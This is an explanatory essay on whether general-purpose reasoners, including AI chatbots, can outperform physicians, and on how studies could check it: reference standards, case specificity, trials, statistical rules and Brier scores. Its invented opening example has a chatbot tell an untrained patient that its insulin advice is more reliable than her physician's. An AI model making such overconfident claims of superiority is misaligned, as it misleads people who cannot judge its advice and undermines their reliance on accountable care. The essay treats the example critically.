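# Can general-purpose reasoners outperform medical experts, and how could anyone check?

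## What is being compared, and what counts as doing better

A general-purpose reasoner is a person or an AI system that has no specialisation in medicine and relies on broad knowledge and general methods of reasoning. Researchers have long asked whether such a reasoner can give better medical judgments than physicians, and the public release of large language models in late 2022 made this an everyday question. Patients now use ChatGPT and other chatbots to look up symptoms, understand test results and explore treatment options, as Sim reports in *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (2026).

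An invented patient, a woman of 68, has had high blood sugar for months despite taking tablets. Her physician recommends one injection of long-acting insulin a day, given by a visiting nurse. She types her symptoms and test results into a general-purpose model (a large language model built for all subjects), and it recommends four injections a day. When she asks, it answers that its judgment on this is more reliable than her physician's. She is the overseer, the person who must decide whether to rely on an adviser's advice, and she has no medical training.

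Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: drawing out the relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what the guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better even than physicians who use AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay "in the loop". Part of the association's case is human connection, which is not one of the five tasks, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. It helps to separate these before looking at any evidence.

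### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who holds that a general reasoner can beat a doctor may have any of three claims in mind.

The *pure-reasoning claim* is that skill in reasoning can replace medical knowledge, so that a good enough reasoner, given the symptoms and test results, could work out what to do without having learned medicine. Without limits, this claim is almost certainly false, since logic alone can't establish that a particular drug damages the kidneys. A weaker version, that reasoning skill makes up for some missing knowledge, can be tested. It assumes a general skill that carries over from problem to problem. Evidence from physicians casts some doubt on that assumption, because their success on one clinical problem only weakly predicts their success on another, which researchers call case specificity.

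Under the *well-read generalist claim*, the reasoner can use medical knowledge but looks it up as needed. Suppose an intelligent outsider spends two weeks reading the medical literature to answer one question about one patient, while a specialist has fifteen minutes and a good memory. If the outsider does better, the likely reasons are time and care in weighing studies. The specialist has seen hundreds of such patients and probably knows which published findings other specialists have quietly stopped believing.

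The *general-purpose model claim* is that a model like the one the woman consulted can outperform physicians. Such a model was not built specifically for medicine, but its training text includes far more medical writing than any physician could read.

Evidence for the general-purpose model claim is not evidence for the pure-reasoning claim, though people easily confuse the two. "General-purpose" describes the range of uses the makers had in mind, and such a model may well recall more medical facts than the physician it outscores. Its higher score doesn't show whether it reasoned better than she did from the same facts or worse from more facts.

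The usual examinations do little to separate these possibilities. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the questions in 11 biomedical question sets using a classifier that agreed with expert labels 81% of the time. Only about a third of the questions needed complex reasoning, and much of the rest could be answered from memory.

The test cases themselves may also have been in a model's training text. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. To check for this problem, they compared its scores on cases from before and after the model's training cutoff. This is a sensible check for memorised answers, but it does not remove medical knowledge, because the model was still trained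 on text about the diseases in the later cases.

Isolating the effect of reasoning in a model would require holding its medical knowledge fixed, for instance by comparing two versions trained on the same text that differ only in how much reasoning training they received. Even that comparison would show only that reasoning helps an adviser who already knows medicine, not that it can replace the knowledge. Conversely, if human generalists do badly against specialists, little follows about models, which already have medical knowledge from their training.

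A model that searches the literature before answering looks more like the well-read generalist. Many specialised medical tools (AI products built or adapted for clinical questions) work this way. Comparing such a tool with a general-purpose model tests whether the adaptation helps, but does not by itself show how either would perform against a physician.

"Physicians" also needs defining. The word may cover trainees, family doctors, or domain experts, meaning doctors who trained and practise in the field in question. They may be working from memory, with reference books, or with the same AI model. A model that outperforms family doctors working from memory does not necessarily outperform a diabetes specialist who can consult reference books.

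### Diagnosis, triage and treatment

Medical judgments also differ in kind. A diagnosis identifies what is wrong with the patient. Triage determines how urgently she needs care and where she should get it, whether in the emergency room tonight, at a clinic this week, or at home. A treatment decision determines what to do about the illness.

Of the tasks being compared, diagnosis comes closest to having an answer that does not depend on the patient's wishes. According to *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, what disease a patient has does not depend on her preferences or on what the local pharmacy stocks, but the choice of treatment depends on both, and it also needs monitoring and frequent adjustment afterwards. Researchers call this wider activity management reasoning. *Management reasoning scripts* defines it as combining clinical information and medical knowledge with the patient's preferences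 and circumstances to make decisions about treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of scarce resources.

*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* gives an example that fits the woman with high blood sugar rather well. A patient clearly has diabetes, and all the biomedical evidence favours several insulin injections a day, but she lives alone, has little family support, and has arthritis too severe for her to inject herself. Cost can also make a treatment impractical. A costly drug may have done well in trials, but a patient who cannot afford it is unlikely to keep taking it, as *Does management reasoning constitute the backbone of the clinical learning environment?* points out in discussing patients' social and economic circumstances.

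Comparing advisers on treatment decisions is difficult because there is often no definitive right answer to check their advice against. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis made by physicians* repeats a warning from the medical educator David Cook and colleagues that it is sometimes very hard to call a treatment decision "correct" or "best".

Some triage errors are much worse than others, since sending a healthy person to hospital wastes an evening, while sending a person with a heart attack home may kill him. For this reason, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses an adviser listed at the outset, as well as measuring accuracy. They also concede that decisions in an emergency department often concern triage, whether the patient goes home or to a ward, and what to do in the next few minutes. An adviser might be better than every doctor there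 at naming diseases and still be no better at making these decisions.

### Four measures of "better"

Suppose the invented patient has arthritic hands, like the woman discussed earlier. Her physician noticed them and arranged for a nurse to give her injections, but she did not think to mention them to the model. Suppose also that an antibody test later shows that she has latent autoimmune diabetes, a slowly developing form in which the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. Physicians can easily mistake it for type 2, which is much more common. The model had identified the condition correctly, while the physician had recorded it as type 2. Whether the model or the physician did better depends on how much weight the comparison gives to the diagnosis and to the arrangements for treatment.

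The model did better when judged by *match with a reference diagnosis*. A reference diagnosis is the answer that the investigators treat as correct when they score a test. Some scoring allows partial credit, as on the Bond score, which Brodeur and colleagues used. An adviser's list of possible diagnoses earns five points if it contains the exact target and none if nothing on it comes close. Longer lists make it easier to score well. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that a diagnosis may be among a model's top few suggestions even when the facts of the case support it only weakly.

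The larger difficulty is the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a disease is present, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference that is free of error. Most studies have no error-free reference, so according to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, they can measure only how well the test agrees with the reference they use.

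When physicians' shared opinion is the reference, an adviser is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. Suppose a panel of physicians supplies the reference diagnoses for 100 cases and gets 90 right. A flawless adviser would disagree with the panel on the other 10 and score 90%. A physician who is right on 86 of the cases the panel got right, and makes the same mistake as the panel on 9 of the other 10, would score 95%, though her true accuracy is 86%. Using an antibody test or a biopsy as the reference mostly avoids this problem, so a study that does so can show that an adviser is better than physicians.

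*Ratings by experts* are the usual method where no reference exists, especially for treatment. Specialists grade the answers, often with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. (Sometimes a language model, called an LLM judge, applies the rubric instead.) Suppose a panel of diabetes specialists reads a vignette, a written patient case used as a test, about the woman and rates her two plans. If the vignette is based only on her test results, it will leave out the arthritis in her hands, and the panel will probably prefer four injections a day. Adding one sentence about the arthritis may well change the panel's mind. The rating therefore depends on what the writer of the vignette thought worth including.

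Experts' ratings can show, up to a point, that an adviser is better than experts. It is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one, so a specialist may well see that a plan improves on her own. But she cannot give credit for an insight that looks to her like a mistake. Some scoring methods leave even less room for an adviser to show that it is better. In the script concordance test, one of the benchmarks that *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) surveys, the adviser says how a new piece of information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, and its marks depend on how a panel of experts' answers were distributed. Simple concordance, which measures how often an adviser's recommendation agrees with that of experts, has the same flaw most clearly, since no adviser can score higher than the experts themselves.

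The model would win easily on *scores for the quality of stated reasoning*. The best known of these is the R-IDEA score, a 10-point scale for how well someone has documented clinical reasoning. It covers the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one and the justification of the alternatives. A model can write all of this out at any length, whereas the physician's note on the woman was two lines long. A poor score for the note may reflect poor thinking or only a lack of time. A high score for the model shows that its written argument was good, but its recommendation could still be wrong.

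The remaining measure is *patient outcomes*, such as deaths, hospital admissions, or, here, the woman's blood sugar after three months. The physician does better on this measure, because the woman could not have managed four injections a day by herself, and the nurse came every morning. But the result could easily have been the reverse. If her disease had advanced faster than usual, one injection a day might have stopped being enough, and she might have ended up in hospital because her physician had the wrong diagnosis.

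The first three measures assess what quality researchers call process. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), a reply to Emanuel and Khosla, the physician Sumant Ranji draws on decades of hospital quality improvement to argue that doing better on a measured process need not mean better care. Some processes are strongly linked to outcomes and others hardly at all. Measuring outcomes avoids relying on anyone's opinion of what is correct, at least when the outcome is as clear as a death. It can also show that an adviser is better than every living physician, if it is. When the adviser states probabilities, investigators can score these against events, for example with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. However, any single outcome depends partly on luck.

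### Control groups, randomisation and blinding

The woman can follow only one of the two plans, so nobody will know how she would have fared on the other. With many patients, investigators can give some the new adviser's advice and others, the control group, whatever it is meant to improve on, then compare the two groups. In medicine the control is often "usual care", which can vary a good deal between clinics and over time. Beating usual care in a clinic with one overworked nurse is a different achievement from beating it in a university hospital. Investigators should therefore describe exactly what usual care consisted of, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials.

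The groups also have to be alike at the start. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may be younger or less ill than people who don't, and would then do better whatever the chatbot told them. Randomisation addresses this by assigning people to groups by chance. It tends to balance both the characteristics investigators know about and those they haven't thought of, and it lets them calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce the difference they see. The person enrolling patients must not be able to predict the next assignment, or she may, with good intentions, steer sicker patients to the treatment she trusts.

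Experiments on written cases can also use random assignment, with physicians rather than patients assigned to work with or without the AI. Some investigators use a historical control instead. In several of their experiments, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's scores with those that physicians had earned on the same cases in earlier studies. This saves a great deal of work, but it depends on the new graders being as strict as the old ones, because more generous grading would raise the model's scores just as better advice would.

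Chance differences between groups shrink as the groups grow, but slowly. Suppose that 10% of patients on usual care are hospitalized within a year, and that better advice would reduce this to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the advice reduced the figure only to 9%, the trial would need about 13,500 in each group. These sample sizes help explain why investigators so often prefer vignettes.

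Blinding guards against a different problem, the influence of people's expectations on what they report. When written answers are compared, it means hiding each answer's source from the raters. Otherwise a specialist who distrusts chatbots may mark the model down, and an enthusiast may mark it up. Removing the names may not be enough, because raters may recognize a model's prose. If they can guess the source correctly, the blinding has failed, so Brodeur and colleagues asked the raters in their emergency-room experiment to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer.

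In a clinic, the patient and the physician usually know whether an AI model is advising them. The people who assess the results can often still be blinded, and the CONSORT guidance recommends this. Blinding them matters a lot for a rating of pain or of the quality of a plan, but very little for death from any cause.

Investigators should choose among the measures in advance. In the case of the woman with diabetes, an investigator who collected all four measures could have reported that either the model or the physician did better, depending on which result the investigator emphasized. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that investigators specify a primary outcome before the trial, choosing the one that matters most to patients and others with a stake in the result, and report any later change and the reason for it.

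## Is clinical reasoning a general skill? Studies of physicians since the 1970s

If skill in reasoning could make up for missing medical knowledge, someone who reasoned well about one patient should also reason well about the next. In the early 1970s, two research groups, at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada, looked for such a general skill in physicians, hoping that medical schools could teach it.

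The Michigan State and McMaster groups both had experienced physicians and students at various levels examine simulated patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way each time. Participants at Michigan State thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a videotape of the consultation afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking, according to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), a review by one of the McMaster investigators. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) reported the Michigan State work. One of the McMaster studies, described in *Problem-Based Learning* (Barrows and Tamblyn, 1980), covered 62 consultations by general physicians chosen at random.

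The two groups described the same process. Within a few minutes the physician thinks of several possible diagnoses, then gathers information to confirm them or rule them out. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. Students were already using it, which was a problem for anyone hoping to teach it. Experts produced better hypotheses than novices, but not more of them, and no faster. The accuracy of a person's early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, a Michigan State dissertation, had also found that the number of hypotheses people entertained made little difference.

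It is only roughly true that students and experienced doctors use the same method. In an earlier study of neurologists, residents (doctors in specialist training) and students, Barrows had the impression that most of the students and residents "did not seem to think at all". Some collected information by routine and tried to put it together at the end, while others focused on one symptom and never considered an alternative. Still, Norman's review found no reasoning process that people acquired as they became experts.

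The investigators also compared each person's success on different problems. The correlations were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.2, if scores follow a bell curve, a physician who beats the average on one problem has about a 56% chance of beating it on the next, compared with 50% by chance. Elstein called this content specificity, but "case specificity" is a more cautious name because it does not presuppose an explanation. *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning* (Eva, 2004) and *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) both report that success on one case is a poor guide to success on another even within a specialty.

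### How many cases it takes to judge an adviser

When correlations are this low, a handful of cases is too few to judge an adviser. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the number of cases needed.

Treat each score as the sum of two parts, the person's general ability and everything peculiar to how that person handled that case, luck included. If scores on two cases correlate at r, ability accounts for a share r of the variance (the spread of the scores) and the peculiarities account for 1 − r. Over k cases, ability pushes every score the same way, so it contributes k²r to the variance of the total. The peculiarities partly cancel out and contribute only k(1 − r). The share due to ability is the test's reliability, R:

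R = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.8, a common target, means that people's scores would correlate at 0.8 with their scores on another set of k similar cases. Setting R = 0.8 in the formula gives k = 4(1 − r)/r. The test therefore needs 36 cases if single cases correlate at 0.1, 16 if they correlate at 0.2, and 10 if they correlate at 0.3.

The woman with diabetes knows that the model identified her autoimmune condition and her physician missed it. If scores on different cases correlate at 0.2, a one-case test has a reliability of 0.2, so this success gives her little reason to prefer the model's advice on anything else. Three more cases would raise the reliability only to 0.5.

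In the 1960s, medical examiners began to use paper simulations in which a student worked through a patient's problem and earned credit for each step. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) reports that students' scores correlated across patients at only 0.1 to 0.2, so a student's score on one case was a poor guide to their score on another. It also reports that experts could not agree on the best route through a case. Examiners then moved towards larger numbers of short cases.

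The figures of 16 and 36 cases depend on who takes the test. The correlation between cases reflects how much people differ in ability relative to everything else that affects their scores, and the people in these studies were fairly similar in ability because all had been admitted to medical school. Suppose that among physicians ability contributes 0.2 to the variance and everything else 0.8. If enough laypeople are added to raise the contribution of ability to 0.8, with the rest unchanged, the correlation between cases rises to 0.8/1.6, or 0.5, and four cases are enough for a reliability of 0.8. A few cases are therefore enough to distinguish a competent adviser from a very poor one, but ranking good advisers takes many more, and showing that one particular good adviser is better than another may take hundreds.

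### Specific knowledge or poor measurement?

The usual explanation for the low correlations is that performance depends on knowledge, which varies by topic. A physician may know a great deal about kidneys and not much about skin, and so do well on kidney problems and badly on skin problems. Gruppen (2016) takes a strong version of this view in *Clinical Reasoning*, stating that knowledge is the key to performance and that general "critical thinking" does little to help. If so, a person should at least perform consistently on two problems that require the same knowledge.

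In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) tested whether clinical reasoning is a general skill. They gave residents and students on clinical placements a series of simulated patients whose problems varied systematically in content, and a multiple-choice test on each diagnosis. Three of the four problem-solving scores correlated poorly even between two presentations of the same problem. Differences in content did not affect the correlations, and none of the scores was related to the multiple-choice results.

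This is hard to explain by differences in knowledge. A resident who has the knowledge for one presentation of a problem presumably has it for the other, so something else must have changed the score. Oddly, Gruppen mentions that performance is inconsistent even across problems with the same diagnosis, but still concludes that knowledge is what counts.

Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed far more data, from three examinations that 6,342 graduating medical students had taken for the Medical Council of Canada. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions per case. About 80% of the error variance (the spread that students' overall ability does not explain) came from questions within cases. If students simply knew some cases and not others, they would instead tend to get all the questions on a case right or all of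 them wrong. The variance from how particular students did on particular questions averaged 0.1106, more than five times the 0.0195 from how they did on particular cases.

Knowledge may still explain this if it comes in pieces smaller than a case. A student may know how to recognise a blood clot in the lung but not which drug to give for it. But a single examination question is also a noisy measure, since people guess and misread. Even with the best arrangement, two or three questions per case, reliability reached only 0.579. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the examination would have to be almost three times as long to reach 0.8.

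Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the whole phenomenon is an artefact of such noise. Measuring a thumb several times with a ruler gives nearly the same length each time, but a student's scores for clinical skill vary across a series of staged consultations, partly because the checklists that raters use are a crude measure. In Kreiter and Bergus's account, psychologists have drawn conclusions about how clinicians think from this measurement error.

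Suppose, to take invented numbers, that two presentations of the same problem correlate at 0.25 and two different problems at 0.2. The standard correction for unreliable measurement divides the second figure by the first, which gives a correlation of 0.8 with perfect measurement. There would then be a strong general skill that the tests had failed to detect. If two presentations of the same problem correlated at 0.8 instead, the corrected figure would be 0.25, and the skill would be specific. The 1985 results look more like the first situation, at least for three of the four scores, although a correction based on such low correlations is very imprecise.

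Some clinical skills do seem to carry over from case to case. Wimmers and Fung (2008), in *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance*, analysed the results of 350 third-year students on five cases, scored separately on history taking, physical examination and communication. Skills that carried across cases accounted for half the variance that their statistical model explained. The best-fitting model treated the three skills as unrelated, so they hardly amount to a single general ability. The study is good evidence that skill at taking a history carries over from patient to patient, but it did not test whether diagnostic accuracy does too, because none of the three scores measured diagnosis.

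Norman worked on both the 1985 and the 2006 studies and still held that knowledge is what makes an expert. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues put "the central role of knowledge" in the subtitle of *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*. Better evidence for this view comes from the experts' superior first hypotheses and from attempts to teach reasoning strategies by themselves. In the experiments that Norman reviewed in 2005, telling people to reason one way rather than another usually changed their accuracy little or not at all. Combining strategies worked somewhat better. Eva describes psychology undergraduates learning to read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Those told both to trust a feeling of familiarity and to check specific features did better than those given only one of these instructions, though all of them had first studied the material.

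### Chess and the memory of experts

Researchers had failed to find a process specific to experts, so in the 1980s they turned to memory and borrowed a method from the study of chess. An expert player who sees a typical mid-game position for five seconds can usually recall exactly where about 80% of the pieces stood. By one estimate, a chess master remembers 50,000 positions. Skill at chess therefore seems to depend heavily on comparing each new position with a store of familiar examples.

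The equivalent test in medicine is to show people a patient's details and see how much they remember. Researchers expected experts to remember more, but by Norman's count they failed to find this far more often than they found it. This is probably because a chess player has to keep track of every piece, while a physician gains little from remembering everything about a patient. In kidney medicine, however, experts did sometimes remember more of the laboratory results. Part of their skill is working out how those numbers affect one another.

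Physicians may still have a store of remembered examples. In one experiment that Norman describes, residents practised on electrocardiograms with brief patient descriptions. Half saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and half saw one in an 80-year-old woman. Later they all saw a tracing with a different abnormality, from a 55-year-old banker. Accuracy was 23% among residents who had seen the earlier banker and 46% among those who had not. Being a banker has no bearing on the diagnosis, so the residents who had seen the earlier banker were probably matching the new patient to him without noticing.

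### Case specificity in language models

Language models have no experience treating patients, but their training text contains many written cases. Researchers have begun to test whether the models' performance is as uneven as a physician's.

Some of the evidence seems to show that models have more of a general ability than people do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, none of them chosen for medicine, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, against the 40–60% that psychologists typically attribute to general intelligence in people. (Even so, a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge correlated at just 0.04.)

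These figures are not comparable to the physicians' 0.1 to 0.3, because a benchmark score averages over many questions, whereas the physicians' correlations compare single problems. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two examinations of 100 cases each would correlate at 0.96 even if single cases correlated at only 0.2. Collections of models also tend to range from very weak to very strong, which raises every correlation, as adding laypeople to a group of physicians would.

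Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 100 multiple-choice questions on each of 11 medical topics. GPT-5, then a leading model, came first on eight topics. But Kimi-k2, which ranked 12th overall, scored nearly a standard deviation higher than GPT-5 on communication skills, though it did poorly on questions about the lungs and kidneys. Luo and colleagues conclude that medical competence is "fundamentally multidimensional". Their data leave room for doubt. They dropped 69 of the 100 communication questions because these did not seem to measure the same thing as the rest, and they advise caution about the scores on that topic. They also tried to fit a single statistical model to all 11 topics but got unstable estimates, which they attribute partly to high correlations between topics.

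Rewording a case comes closer to the 1985 experiment. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models' triage recommendations on original and altered versions of the same cases, keeping only those on which clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Accuracy still fell, by an average of 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, and by 14.2 for DeepSeek. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of instability. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four systems that interpret pathology slides, paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that repeating evidence or adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about sunny weather, affected which diagnosis a model submitted, a mistake rather similar to that of the residents who had met the banker.

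Models also handle some parts of a case better than others. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models, which on average scored 23 percentage points higher for the diagnosis than for weighing the alternatives. The three models in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) were nearly perfect on the final diagnosis and weakest at choosing tests. The woman therefore can't infer from the model's correct diagnosis that it was also right about her injections.

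The unevenness of models may be worse than that of physicians because different models can share the same weak spots. As Eva points out, no two medical students have exactly the same experiences, so their weak spots should differ. *ClinEdge* (2026) found the same failures in models from several companies and suggests that shared training data may be the cause. Clinicians had picked its cases, all of them real, because each contained something likely to defeat pattern matching, so the result may not hold for ordinary cases. If it does, asking a second model is a weaker check than asking a second physician.

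### The argument from domain specificity

It is tempting to conclude from the research on physicians that a generalist cannot beat one. Written out, the argument seems to be this:

1. Success on one clinical problem is a poor guide to success on another.
2. This is because success depends on knowledge specific to the problem, and not on a general skill in reasoning.
3. A generalist lacks that knowledge.
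4. Nothing else that a generalist has can make up for the lack.
5. Therefore, a generalist cannot give better medical judgments than a physician.

There is good evidence that physicians' and medical students' success on one problem carries over poorly to another, at least when investigators compare single problems. The studies did not include intelligent outsiders, but there is no obvious reason to expect steadier results from them. Models, too, can be right about one part of a case and wrong about another. But a physician who handles one heart patient well may handle the next one badly, which gives an outsider a chance of beating her on the second. Eva compares this inconsistency to the results of a reading study that used 11 tests. Good readers did better on average, yet 56% of them had a deficit on at least one test, and 58% of the poor readers showed superior skill on at least one. Case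 specificity makes it likely that outsiders will sometimes win, but it also makes a single win poor evidence that they are better in general.

The specific-knowledge explanation is doubtful whoever the generalist is, because scores on the same problem agreed so poorly. A weaker version is more plausible: someone who has never heard of a disease will not think of it, however well they reason. This version is enough for the argument against an outsider who really is ignorant.

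A human outsider and a model differ most in whether they lack medical knowledge. The outsider lacks it at the start, and reading can supply only part of it. A general-purpose model has medical knowledge from its training, so the premise that the generalist lacks it is mostly false, and the argument fails against such a model, at least in this form. To defend the argument, someone would have to say that the knowledge that matters is the kind clinicians pick up from patients and never write down. The experiment with the banker gives this some support, since the residents were evidently drawing on remembered cases, but in that experiment the memories misled them.

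The remaining premise is that nothing can make up for missing knowledge. Gruppen notes that people, including physicians, take mental shortcuts and make predictable errors when judged against formal models of decision-making. An outsider with plenty of time might avoid enough of these errors to offset some ignorance, and so might a model, if it did not make similar errors. The Michigan State and McMaster studies could not have shown whether this happens, because they included only physicians and medical students. They also dealt with diagnosis. Norman concedes at the end of his review that researchers know little about what influences physicians' treatment decisions, and the choice between one injection a day and four is a treatment decision.

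## Predicting medical results: statistical rules, generalist forecasters and specialists

A good enough method may make up for some ignorance of medicine, and the oldest evidence for this comes from simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical rules with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violent behaviour. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

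This kind of statistical rule takes a few facts about a person, gives each a weight and adds them up. A statistician chooses the weights that would have best predicted the known outcomes of past patients.

Grove, Zald and colleagues later collected 136 such comparisons on human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). The rules seldom did worse than the clinicians. They were more accurate in 63 comparisons and less accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. Some of their larger advantages were in detecting throat infections, diagnosing gastrointestinal disorders and predicting suicide attempts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives the advantage of statistical methods across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance as 0.12 standard deviations, which is small.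 If accuracy follows a bell curve, a rule picked at random would beat a person picked at random about 53% of the time.

Meehl thought that clinicians did worse than statistical rules partly because they neglected base rates, meaning how often an outcome occurs among similar people. Clinicians are also inconsistent. In an experiment by Lewis Goldberg (1970), 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time.

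A formula is hardly a general-purpose reasoner, since it works for only one question and needs records of many similar patients. But the person who builds it may be a generalist. With the right records, a statistician who has never examined a patient can make better forecasts than clinicians. This comes close to the well-read generalist claim, but it doesn't support the pure-reasoning claim, because the records take the place of medical knowledge.

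### When a clinician's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about experts but found that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition that develops under two conditions. The situation must offer regular cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

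Nurses in neonatal intensive care are their medical example. In a study from 1993, these nurses could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An outsider who had read everything in print would have missed some of these signs, so the nurses are better evidence than the residents and the banker that clinicians can have useful knowledge nobody has written down. (Researchers did then write it down, in a training programme for new nurses.)

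Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein class medicine as a whole as fairly regular. But in 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed physicians both among the professions whose experts perform well and among those whose experts perform badly. Kahneman and Klein call this mix fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Clinicians seem to be weak at estimating how long patients with incurable cancer will live, since *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* reports that their intuitive estimates are mostly inaccurate and too optimistic. In a trial of treatment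 for self-injury, therapists predicted correctly for 63% of patients whether the self-injury would stop, against 67% for a statistical model, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) found no sign that the therapists' predictions improved as they treated more patients, or that they were more accurate when the therapists felt more confident.

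The physician treating the woman with diabetes judged both her insulin dose and her type of diabetes. The physician's intuition is likely to be better about doses, because she sees a dose's effect on blood sugar within days but may not find out for years if she records the wrong type.

On this account, formulas do best where cues are weak, because they can pick up faint regularities and use them consistently. Kahneman and Klein say that studies in Meehl's tradition have not shown clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. So Meehl's results give no reason to expect that a formula would have beaten the nurses.

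### The Brier score

Probabilities are harder to score than yes-or-no predictions. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* asks how to judge a prediction that a patient has a 40% chance of surviving two weeks, since either outcome is compatible with it. The usual method is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The 40% forecast scores 0.36 if the patient survives and 0.16 if the patient dies.

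Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose that 40% of trials succeed. Someone who says 40% every time scores 0.36 on the successes and 0.16 on the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. More generally, if an event has probability b and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The term b(1 − b) comes from uncertainty that only more information could reduce, and (q − b)² is the penalty for forecasting anything other than b. A forecaster who wants a low score should therefore state what she believes. To score better than the base rate would, she has to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

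The formula also shows why scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. If 5% of patients die, a forecaster who says 5% for everyone scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any individual patient. Comparisons between advisers, including checks on an AI model's own predictions, need to use the same questions for all of them and the base rate as a benchmark.

### Oncologists forecasting trials in their own field

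Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, asked 137 cancer specialists for the probability that a trial would succeed on its primary outcome. Each forecast five ongoing trials in their own subspecialty (lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer). Their average Brier score was 0.29, which was better than the 0.33 expected from picking probabilities at random but worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An algorithm trained on base rates scored 0.19. If 40% of trials succeed, giving every trial the same probability could not score that well, so the algorithm presumably used different rates for different kinds of trial.

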